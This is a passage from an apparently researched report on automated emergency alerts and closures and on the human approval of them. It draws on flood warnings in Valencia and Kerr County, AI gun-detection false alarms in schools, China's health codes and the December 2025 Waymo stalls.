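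Software that monitored the ravine might have done more to warn people. The river authority's gauges already measured the flow automatically, but a warning reached the control centre as an email that somebody had to read. A rule that sent an alert when the flow passed a set level could have sent one by 18:43 at the latest, 88 minutes before the real alert. Some people would already have been in the water by then, since Ara puts the start of the overflow at about 18:00. Sending the alert earlier would have required a lower threshold, and the gauge had been misleading that afternoon, when two earlier emails reported that the flow was falling. A rule that stood down when the flow fell would have stood down as the committee did, but it would have kept checking the gauge, which the committee did not.

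Emergency calls were another source of evidence. People began reporting the overflow at 5:10 p.m., according to Ara's *The DANA judge asserts that the Mazón government "knew perfectly well"* (2025), and operators received 2,438 calls between 5 and 6 p.m. Nobody had time to analyse them. Suárez told the inquiry that future systems should group calls into incidents. A trained model could plausibly do that, though such calls only start once the water has arrived.

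Sending the alert faster would not have corrected its wording. Suárez's first draft told people to move to higher places. The 18:38 version dropped this and told them to stay at home, and the alert sent at 20:11 told them to avoid travelling. In November 2026 the judge described staying put as the wrong measure for ground floors and garages (Marco, 2026, *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"*). Software that sent the 18:38 text within seconds could have kept some people where they were most likely to drown. Flood experts therefore need to agree on the text of automatic alerts beforehand, for each place and type of flood.

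The region has since sent alerts earlier. In September 2025 it issued one at 3:28 p.m., before a storm arrived and soon after the weather agency's red warning, according to Ara's *The DANA judge wants to compare the last ES-Alert shipment*. But in March 2026 Suárez said that neither Spain nor the region had yet approved a general procedure for using ES-Alert.

### Kerr County, July 2025

On 4 July 2025 the Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County, Texas, in the middle of the night, killing 117 people. The county could send its own warnings through CodeRED, a service that calls and texts phones. This timeline combines the Inspector General's review with records and testimony reported by Scripps News, The Texas Tribune and the San Antonio station KSAT (2025).

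| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:14 | The Weather Service sends a flash flood warning to phones |
| 2:52 | The first emergency call comes in |
| About 3:00 | The river at Hunt reaches flood stage |
| 3:38 to 4:42 | Forecasters ring county officials several times and get no answer |
| 4:03 | The Weather Service upgrades the warning to a flash flood emergency |
| 4:22 | A firefighter asks for a CodeRED alert; the dispatcher says a supervisor must approve it |
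| 4:23 | The supervisor approves it, according to the sheriff |
| 5:01 | The alert goes out, according to the sheriff |
| 5:10 | The river at Hunt peaks at 11.4 metres |

It is unclear when the CodeRED flood alert in Kerrville was sent. The Texas Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials' messages show lack of information* (2025) cites city records that show a CodeRED message arriving at 5:02 a.m., but KSAT found no record of any alert before 5:34 a.m. Good Morning America reports that some residents received theirs after 10 a.m.

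If the sheriff's account is right, approval took one minute and sending the alert took another 38, so most of the delay came after the approval that the dispatcher's reply had made look like the cause. Full delegation would have saved only the first minute. Software can do the sending step in seconds once somebody has prepared it. Nobody senior was following the flood, either. The county's top two emergency officials told legislators at a hearing that they had been asleep, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported.

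CodeRED also reached only part of the population, because it depends on subscribers. The county could have used IPAWS to reach every phone in the area but did not do so as the water rose, according to NBC 5's *FEMA records show Kerr County didn't alert all cellphones as flooding began*.

After a flood in 2015, nearby Hays County installed 30 electronic gauges that officials use to decide when to close flood gates and sound sirens, according to KTNV. Kerr County studied such a system but never paid for one. If a reading from the gauge at Hunt had triggered an alert, it could have gone out at about 3:00, some 80 minutes before the firefighter asked for one. But Camp Mystic, a summer camp where 27 campers and counsellors died, lies about five miles upstream of Hunt, so its warning would have had to come from rainfall data or a gauge higher up the river.

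The camp had received a warning. According to the Texas Tribune (2026), the state legislature's investigators concluded that the 1:14 warning left time to move the children to higher ground and that the camp did not evacuate them in advance. Its managers had taken away the counsellors' phones and given them no radios. Faster phone alerts would not have reached those counsellors, but a siren or a camp manager assigned to stay awake might have.

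Kerr County now has flood sirens, but as of July 2026 it had not said what rainfall or river level would set them off, according to Texas Standard's *Kerr County has new flood sirens*. Legislators plan to use the investigators' findings to draft new laws in 2027.

### Do false alarms make people ignore later ones?

After the Hawaii alert, an official at the FCC said this "cry of wolf" had damaged the credibility of alerts. Members of Congress warned after the Los Angeles alert that people might ignore the next one, Government Technology reported. Neither statement came with data. Research on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings has produced conflicting results. Most of it concerns tornado warnings in the United States, roughly three-quarters of which are false alarms.

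*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people, other things being equal. The study measured deaths but did not observe whether people ignored warnings. Areas where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also be more dangerous for reasons the study did not account for.

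Surveys come closer to measuring behaviour, although the two described here relied on what people said they did or would do. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people were less likely to protect themselves in counties with more false warnings, even though their impressions of the false-alarm rate bore little relation to the real one. However, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, found that a county's real false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Those who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

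*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes a laboratory experiment in which volunteers decided whether to salt a town's roads, using advice from a program that sometimes predicted frost wrongly. They made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling them the probability of frost helped more. Volunteers who salted too often only lost points in a game, so the experiment is a much weaker test of how people respond to false alarms than a real evacuation, where they may have to leave home at night with children.

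These studies suggest that people tolerate a fair number of false alarms about a familiar hazard, but that very frequent false alarms could still have a substantial effect on deaths. They provide little evidence about the effect of a single spectacular error like Hawaii's. They also concern people who heard the warning, whereas phone users can switch most alerts off. Burnet County's *After Action Review Executive Summary* (2026), from another part of central Texas, says that Texas has the highest opt-out rate for wireless alerts in the country. It is unclear how much false or irrelevant alerts contribute to this. But someone who has opted out also misses true alerts, and a survey of how people respond to warnings would not count that person as having ignored one.

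### Which hazards suit automatic sending

The case for sending alerts automatically is strongest for earthquakes. Instruments measure the hazard directly, a person cannot react quickly enough to send the alert, and the advice to take cover is the same nearly everywhere and causes little disruption when followed.

An emergency office has no sensor of its own for missile attacks and depends on word from the military. Attacks are so rare that even a very good detector would produce mostly false alarms, and a false alarm terrifies a whole population. It makes sense for a person to send the alert, provided that a second officer first confirms it with the military. A missile's flight time is roughly 20 minutes, so the second officer can spend a minute checking.

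A person should decide when to send a wildfire evacuation alert, because the fire's path depends on wind, terrain and where crews can hold it back, and an order that sends everyone onto the same road can itself be dangerous. Software can still quickly map the area to be alerted and block the alert if the outline of that area is missing.

River floods are the hardest case when deciding how far to automate alerts. Gauges measure the water directly, as seismometers measure shaking, but the lead time runs from minutes to hours. Many river floods would suit a short veto window, in which the software prepares the agreed text once the gauge passes its threshold and sends the alert after five minutes unless somebody cancels it. In Kerr County, the alert would have gone out while the officials slept. In Valencia, officials who wanted to wait would have had to cancel the alert, though one who feared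 a stampede could still have done so.

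## Lockdowns triggered by software that classifies people

Most of the software described so far measures something physical, such as the height of a river or the shaking of the ground. Schools and governments also use software that classifies people as armed or unarmed, or as infectious or safe, so a lockdown or a closed gate depends on how the software classifies one person.

### Judging a person and measuring a hazard

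"Threat" has no agreed scale like the metres used to measure water depth, so people can dispute what counts as a threat even when the sensor works correctly. A school wants to stop somebody who intends to shoot, but a camera can only detect shapes that look like a gun. A toy, a stage prop or a police officer's pistol may look like one without justifying a lockdown. Disease risk is even less clearly defined. A rule might keep people at home because they sat near an infected passenger. If they never fall ill, officials can say they applied the rule correctly, while the people kept at home can call it a false alarm.

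The harm from a false alarm is also less evenly shared when software classifies people. A needless road closure costs each driver some time, but a pupil whom software mistakes for a gunman may face armed police. Comparing the harm a closure causes with the harm it prevents can show that a policy is worthwhile on average, but that is little comfort to someone who did nothing wrong and had no say in the policy.

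Errors are also harder to count. If sensors miss a debris flow, the debris is still on the road afterwards, but if a camera misses a gun that a pupil brings to school and takes home, there is no trace of the miss. Unlike rock and water, people also react to the system. For example, someone planning an attack can keep the gun in a bag until the last moment.

### From the camera to the locked door

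Camera-based weapon detection uses a trained classifier, while most closures rely on fixed rules. ZeroEyes, one of the larger vendors, trained its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm, according to TechSpot. Such software typically scores how closely part of an image resembles a gun and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold detects more guns but also causes more false alarms from objects such as umbrellas and phones.

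| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Security cameras film corridors and grounds | The gun is in a bag, too far away or out of view |
| Classifier | Software searches the images for guns | A harmless object scores as a gun, or a gun scores too low |
| Human reviewer | Staff of the vendor or the school confirm or cancel the alert | The reviewer passes a false alert or cancels a true one |
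| School | Staff decide whether to lock down and call the police | Somebody acts on an alert that a colleague has cancelled |
| Police | Officers go to the school | They arrive expecting an armed person |
| Doors | Staff or software lock them | The lock shuts a pupil out in the corridor |

The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), an interim report to the state legislature, found that four of Maryland's 24 school districts used weapon-detection cameras and six were considering them. It advises that a person check every alert, because none of the systems is fully accurate. School safety staff usually do this, and some vendors sell a review service at extra cost.

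Prior approval is therefore the usual arrangement, but the software can also work without it. Omnilert, which supplies Baltimore County, claims its system can notify police or lock doors automatically, according to Center Maryland's *Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI* (2023).

### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting with teammates outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, eating crisps after football practice. Omnilert sent an alert at 7:04 p.m., according to a timeline from school officials that The Baltimore Banner published. Safety staff looked at the image and cancelled the alert by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. School hours were over, so the officer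 called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23.

The officers had received a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The software had only assigned a score to an image, and reviewers had rejected the result two minutes later. The message that reached the officers included neither the uncertainty nor the correction.

Four current and former students sued Omnilert in November 2026, in a case their lawyers describe in *Omnilert Litigation* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law). The complaint alleges that officers drew guns, ordered the four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. It also alleges that Omnilert's reviewers had seen the image first, missed the error and forwarded the alert. No court has tested these claims. Omnilert said it was reviewing the lawsuit and was "truly sorry" for the students' fear, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert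 on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's report.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why the cancellation was missed. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image. The investigators thought zooming in on a phone could lead someone to overlook the later text cancelling the alert. School officials said administrators had been trained in person, but the investigators could not verify this because nobody supplied attendance records.

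Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The Maryland Center explains that schools alert several people for redundancy, so that a real gun does not go unnoticed because one person is away from the phone. But if any recipient can call the police, the group works like a set of sensors in which a single vote is enough. Suppose each of 15 people has a 1% chance of missing a cancellation and acting on the alert. The chance that at least one of them does so is

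$$1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 0.14$$

or about one in seven. The reviewers at Kenwood made the right decision quickly, but they had no power to stop the others from acting on the original message. Prior approval works only if nobody can act before the approval or after a refusal.

The inspector general advised the district to review how many people receive alerts and to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees the same thing. The students' lawyers propose a stronger check that would require dispatchers to confirm an alert is still active before sending officers. This would probably have prevented the armed response, because the principal reported the alert eleven minutes after the cancellation. It would also slightly delay the response to every real emergency.

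The sources disagree about what the software mistook for a gun. The company blamed how the crisp packet was lit, along with other features of the image. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, and said the packet alone had not triggered it. A classifier's score doesn't come with a reason, so people have to infer one from the picture, whereas an engineer could compare a water gauge's reading with the threshold.

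Allen is Black, and his family believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no evidence of bias, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The Baltimore Banner's explanation is that the software considers moving objects and takes no account of race. That explanation is incomplete, because a detector with no information about race can still make more mistakes with one group, for instance if it is worse at telling a dark object from a dark hand in poor light. Comparing false alerts among students of different races would provide better evidence, but it wouldn't show whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which Allen's grandfather also questioned.

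The district retrained its administrators in November 2025. That month, police searched another of its schools after an alert and found no threat, according to AI Incident Database's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025).

### The clarinet in Florida

Police came to Kenwood even though the reviewers had rejected the alert, but at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, the reviewers themselves made the mistake. On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes software flagged a student there who was wearing camouflage clothing and holding a clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to a police report quoted in WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025).

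ZeroEyes sends such images to its own analysts, who are supposed to confirm them before anyone calls the school or the police. Reason's *Brickbat* (2025) reports that the analysts confirmed the threat and alerted the police, and the school went into lockdown. An officer searched classrooms without finding a gunman. Zalaznick's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* quotes The Washington Post as reporting that dispatchers then looked at the image more closely and told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument.

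So the image contained enough information to raise doubts, but the vendor's analysts still approved it. They may have been in a hurry, or they may have thought a missed gunman would be far worse than a needless lockdown. Either way, the human check added little independent evidence, because the analysts judged the same picture as the software and the boy's clothes and posture could mislead both. A camera at another angle, or a call to the band teacher, would have given them new information.

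### How often the detectors are wrong

In Baltimore County, the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of alerts required a call to the police. In their complaint, the students restate this as more than 99% of alerts being false positives, which is close but not identical, because an alert about a real gun on an officer's belt would also need no police response. The inspector general's figure is still a better guide to how seriously to take an alert than the software's confidence score, which the complaint puts at 90% for the Kenwood alert, according to Bot Mutiny. That score measures how strongly the image resembled a gun to the classifier, while the chance that a gun was there also depends on how rare guns are in schools.

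The detector may rarely make mistakes even though few of its alerts are useful. The district has about 9,500 cameras and has received thousands of alerts since 2023. If the total were 3,000 over two years, each camera would have raised a false alert about once every six years. Few people would complain about a smoke detector with that rate, but across 9,500 cameras it means someone has to deal with about four alerts a day.

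None of this shows how many guns the cameras miss. Omnilert's software was running at a Nashville school in January 2025 when a gunman opened fire, and it gave no alert beforehand, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. The firm had marketed it as able to detect guns "before a shot is fired". Omnilert says the gunman was too far from the cameras for an accurate reading. A survivor sued Omnilert and the software's installer in May 2026.

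A single miss or false alarm cannot establish an error rate, and the public record contains little else. The Maryland Center's interim report gives no detection or false-alarm rates and leaves formal evaluation of how well the systems work to a final report, due on 1 December 2026. TechSpot says that ZeroEyes has released little data and that Florida officials would not disclose whether their $250,000 subscription had ever stopped a real threat. School staff could measure the miss rate themselves by warning the police, carrying replica guns past randomly chosen cameras in an empty building, and counting the alerts. Repeating this at various distances would test Omnilert's explanation for the miss in Nashville, and repeating it at dusk and in rain would show how much light and weather affect detection.

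### What the saved seconds are worth

Defenders of these systems argue that seconds matter in a shooting. ZeroEyes describes the goal as saving "precious time" in an emergency. The argument is sound if the gun is visible for long enough and somebody can use the warning.

Suppose a gunman draws a rifle in front of an entrance camera and takes 40 seconds to walk the 60 metres to the nearest classroom, at 1.5 metres a second. If the software takes five seconds to detect the rifle and a reviewer takes another 20 to confirm it, the teacher has 15 seconds to lock the door. Locks that the software triggers without a reviewer would shut 35 seconds before the gunman arrived. But if he doesn't take the rifle out of his bag until he reaches the classroom door, neither system gives any warning.

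Skipping the review therefore helps most with doors. It matters less for the police, who took six minutes to reach Kenwood after the principal's report. Officers could set off while a reviewer checks the image and turn back if the reviewer cancels the alert, as long as the cancellation reaches them. A needless lock also does less harm. It interrupts lessons and frightens children, whereas needlessly sending armed officers to confront a child could get that child killed. Automatic locking could still leave pupils in a corridor with the gunman, so a school that wants it needs doors that people can always open from the inside and a way to let in anyone left outside.

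There is little evidence yet that the time saved prevents injuries. Seven Maryland districts told the Maryland Center that detection systems had increased safety, and some described a strong deterrent effect. Those answers cover walk-through metal detectors as well as cameras, and they come from districts that chose to install the systems. The Center found no definitive research showing that the systems reduce incidents.

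### China's health codes

A school lockdown confines everyone in the building because of one suspected person. During the pandemic, China used software that could bar one person from a station or shop while leaving it open to everyone else.

Each resident had a coloured code on a phone. Local governments ran their own versions with different rules, generally based on travel history, test results, contact with known cases and self-reported health. Green allowed a person to move about, while yellow and red brought restrictions. A red code meant the holder should be in quarantine or isolating at home, according to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. People scanned a code at the entrances of railway stations, hotels and other venues, as Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Hit With Red Health Codes* describes, and the colour on the screen, often checked only by a guard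 looking at the phone, determined whether they could go in.

The best argument for the codes is that restricting the contacts of infected people could avoid a citywide lockdown. In a hypothetical city of 10 million people, 500 people are known to be infected, and each has 50 recent contacts. Giving all the contacts red codes would confine 25,000 people, or one resident in 400. Even if only one contact in 20 were infected, 23,750 people would stay home needlessly, far fewer than the millions a general lockdown would confine.

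The comparison assumes that the codes would be enough to stop the outbreak. Let $R$ be the number of people whom each infected person would infect without the codes, and let $s$ be the share of those infections that the codes prevent. The outbreak shrinks only if $R(1-s) < 1$, which means

$$s > 1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

The codes have to prevent more than two-thirds of infections when $R = 3$ and more than 87.5% when $R = 8$. The higher figure is very hard to reach when some people spread the virus before anyone knows they have it. A system that worked against one variant can therefore fail against a more contagious one. Shanghai had health codes in the spring of 2022 and still confined most of its 25 million residents for about two months. The codes therefore could not always prevent a citywide closure, although they may have prevented or shortened others.

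### The red codes in Zhengzhou

In April 2022, several small rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their money. In June, depositors from other provinces travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest or try to recover their savings. Some told Luo (2022) that they left home with green health codes, which turned red when they scanned in at the city's main railway station. Others arrived with green codes, and Shine reports that theirs turned red after somebody identified them as depositors with a grievance.

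China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that the city's disciplinary authorities found that officials had abused their power to turn codes red for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. The software had not malfunctioned. Feng Xianbin, a senior official on the city's political and legal affairs committee, made the decision with the head of the city's Communist Youth League, and three others carried it out. Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China’s Health Code System* (2022) identifies those punished as four officials and a data company executive. Reports differ on how many people the five targeted. Zhang's *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* gives a figure of more than 1,000, while a Reuters report in The Star, *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022), refers to thousands.

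In Zhengzhou, officials put people they had chosen, including protesters, in the red category. Stations and hotels then enforced it, and a guard at a gate could not tell a protester's red code from an infected traveller's. A more accurate model of infection risk would not have helped, because officials assigned these red codes directly. Checking who had sent the command was the remedy when outsiders stopped Polish trains with false radio signals. It would not have worked in Zhengzhou, because the people who gave the order had real authority over the system.

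The depositors could recognise the abuse because many customers of the same few banks had the same experience and complained publicly. One traveller with an unexplained red code would probably have assumed that an infected person had been on the train. This makes a closure aimed at individuals easier to abuse than a general one. Contact rules can spare the rest of a city because they are precise, but the same precision lets officials restrict a small group without much resistance. The red codes did not affect other travellers, whereas shutting the whole station to keep depositors out would have stranded thousands of other passengers and forced officials to explain why.

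Some depositors remained worried after the five were punished. In July some depositors' codes turned red again, and many turned green as soon as their holders rang a city hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* reported that the cause was unknown, so it would be wrong to assume a second abuse. But if a phone call was enough to clear a red code, the code was very unlikely to have been based on a positive test.

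Fixed rules could make such abuse harder. The software could be set to turn a person's code red only when it has a matching test result or contact record, to show the person that reason, and to report every manual change to an auditor outside the city government. Officials could still forge a record, but they would have to do so for each person they targeted, and each forgery would leave evidence that the person could challenge.

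## What human approval adds and what it costs

A human reviewer can stop a false closure or approve it, and either way the review takes time. Reviewers at Kenwood High School rejected a false gun alert within two minutes, while reviewers in Florida approved an alert that mistook a clarinet for a gun. Whether human approval makes a closure safer depends on how much time the reviewer has and what they can find out in that time.

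### The time budget

A person can approve a closure only in the time left after subtracting what the software needs to send its command and what the equipment needs to move:

$$T_{\text{approval}} = T_{\text{warning}} - T_{\text{transmission}} - T_{\text{closing}}$$

| Closure | Warning | Transmission and closing | Left for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train at 100 km/h, warned of an earthquake | 10 seconds | 28 seconds | None |
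| Iwate's tsunami gates, with the 2011 wave at Ofunato | 29 minutes | 16 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Maeslant barrier, December 2023 | 20.5 hours | 5 hours | 15.5 hours |

The Iwate row applies today's gates to the 2011 tsunami. Iwate Prefecture's *美しい県土づくりＮＥＷＳ 2026年３月号* (2026) puts the earthquake at 14:46 and the tsunami warning at 14:49. The gauge at Ofunato recorded at least 8 metres at 15:18, then broke. The automatic gates close within 19 minutes of an earthquake, so they would have closed by 15:05, 13 minutes before that reading. An approver would have had at most those 13 minutes, because water can reach a gate before the wave peaks.

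The number of gates matters too. In July 2025 the system closed 225 gates. Someone approving them one at a time in 13 minutes would have about three and a half seconds for each. Approving them all at once is quicker, but the approver can't then consider whether people are still on the seaward side of a particular gate.

Designers also have to plan for late answers. Suppose a duty officer in Iwate responds in time nine times out of ten. If closing the gates requires prior approval, they stay open the tenth time, a failure rate ten times the legal limit for the Maeslant barrier. With a veto window, the gates close unless the officer objects, so a missed response matters only if the warning was false. Prior approval therefore suits closures where there is plenty of time or a late answer does little harm. A veto window suits closures with a few minutes to spare, and braking a train has to be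 fully delegated to the software.

Having enough time doesn't by itself make approval worthwhile, which is why the Maeslant barrier closes without it despite the hours to spare.

### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, argues that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have the control to take it. Someone reviewing a closure therefore needs independent information, time, competence and the authority to refuse. The Florida analysts lacked independent information, and the Kenwood reviewers lacked the power to enforce their refusal.

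A reviewer can also make things worse by refusing a closure that was needed. As before, let $P$ be the probability that the danger is real, $C$ the cost of closing and $L$ the loss that closing would avert. Let $r$ be the share of false closures that the reviewer stops, and $m$ the share of real ones that the reviewer refuses or approves too late. Approval reduces the expected loss if

$$(1-P)\,r\,C > P\,m\,(L-C)$$

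Suppose $L$ is 200 times $C$ and the reviewer stops 90% of false closures. If only 1% of the software's triggers are real, approval helps as long as the reviewer blocks fewer than 45% of the real ones. If half the triggers are real, that limit falls to 0.45%. A reviewer who sometimes blocks real closures can therefore help when the software is usually wrong, but may do more harm than good when it is more accurate.

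The same inequality shows why a reviewer needs independent information. A reviewer who sees only the word "danger" on a screen cannot tell true alerts from false ones, so they refuse both at the same rate and $r$ equals $m$. The condition then reduces to $C > P \times L$, which holds only when the software should not have ordered the closure. Changing the threshold would then achieve more than adding the reviewer. A second camera or a phone call to somebody on site can make $r$ larger than $m$.

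### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers who have independent information don't always use it. Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's advice, can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young members of the public from an earlier survey. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds they could check the advice against the picture.

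In those rounds, the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between participants, the rates were about 18% and 8%.

Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, more often than they over-relied on the AI. These rejections include every case where someone kept a first answer against correct advice, whether they distrusted the AI or were confident in their own judgement. Wrongly rejecting a machine's advice can be as deadly as over-relying on it. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

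The cadets' training may not explain their lower rate, because the two groups differed in other ways. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. Skill may not be the explanation either, since practice scores did not predict automation bias in the statistical analysis. The two groups also took the test three years apart.

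In medical studies, wrong AI advice has reduced people's accuracy by amounts ranging from small to very large. In a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

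The X-ray readers, like the cadets, gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may explain part of this difference. A control room could copy this by showing the reviewer the camera image first and the software's verdict a few seconds later, if there is time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra work. An approval screen with one button for "yes" and a form to fill in for "no" therefore encourages the reviewer to agree.

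These studies probably exaggerate automation bias, because most of their participants were not doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four gave experts tasks that matched their work, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the others paid online workers to make judgments in which they had no stake, such as whether a defendant would reoffend.

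A radiologist reads scans every day, but a control room expert who approves flood gate closures may see one real case in several years. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people the rest, which tend to be the hardest. People then lose skill in the work they no longer do, so when the machine fails they face an unusual situation with less practice than before. Monitoring the machine is a poor remedy, because people lose concentration when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs human intervention, may require the most spending on training.

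Reliable software can also make its users less careful. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The Maeslant barrier's repair team gets only one full test closure a year. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend simulation-based training and exercises, which let staff practise failures far more often than real storms would.

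### The driverless cars that waited for an answer

Approval can also fail when too many requests arrive at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for an answer. This form of prior approval treats standing still as the safe state, even though a car stopped in a junction can block everyone behind it.

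Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) says in a filing to the California regulator that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed where they were. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

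Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

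*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked its route, and that a public transit vehicle was delayed 41 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, up from six on the previous Saturday. It thinks the true number was much higher, because its staff put emergencies before paperwork.

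Requests for a human override also had to wait in a queue. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars.

### How a queue builds

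In an invented example, ten remote workers each need one minute per request, so together they can answer ten a minute. On a normal evening, six requests arrive each minute and cars seldom wait. If a blackout raises the rate to 15 a minute, the backlog grows by five cars every minute.

| Time since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50 | 5 minutes |
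| 30 minutes | 150 | 15 minutes |
| 55 minutes | 275 | 27.5 minutes |

If the company suspends service after 55 minutes and requests drop to four a minute, the workers reduce the backlog by six cars a minute and need another 46 minutes to clear it. Such a delay may help explain why the city received most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service.

The real queue was more complicated. A waiting car makes no new requests, which slows the queue's growth, but it can also block other cars, which then can't move even if a worker approves their requests. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers may have had to free them in a particular order.

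Queues form even when staff can keep up on average. For example, one reviewer might need a minute per alert on average, with alerts arriving at random and some taking longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, an alert waits an average of one minute if the reviewer is busy half the time, four minutes at 80% and nine minutes at 90%. In Iwate, a nine-minute wait would use up most of the time for approval. Idle time keeps the wait short, though a manager who sees a reviewer idle half the day may think the post is overstaffed.

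Keeping enough staff on duty for the worst evening is expensive. Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Outsiders can't work out how many it would have needed in December because the company hasn't published enough about request rates and handling times.

Waymo chose to reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote workers. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, told a city hearing that cars there need not contact remote workers at dark signals, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. One decision about the region replaces hundreds about single junctions, and each car there can then proceed without asking for approval. This removes the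 queue, but a mistake in marking the region affects every car in it.

Waymo introduced the original check out of caution in its early days and now considers it unsuited to the size of its fleet. The best evidence of whether the check was worth having would be how often remote workers answered "no" and how often that answer was right. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies Senator Ed Markey questioned disclosed how often remote workers intervene.

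Remote workers can also introduce errors. All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office (2026) says a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on that claim.

Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter from the mayor citing reports that manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed". If the reports are right, the city still could not rely on the overrides seven months after the blackout, though a fix for blackouts would not necessarily help with crowds.

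### Matching oversight to the decision

No single arrangement suits every closure, so several authors have proposed ways to choose one. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four modes of oversight. The last column of this table lists a closure from earlier sections for each mode.

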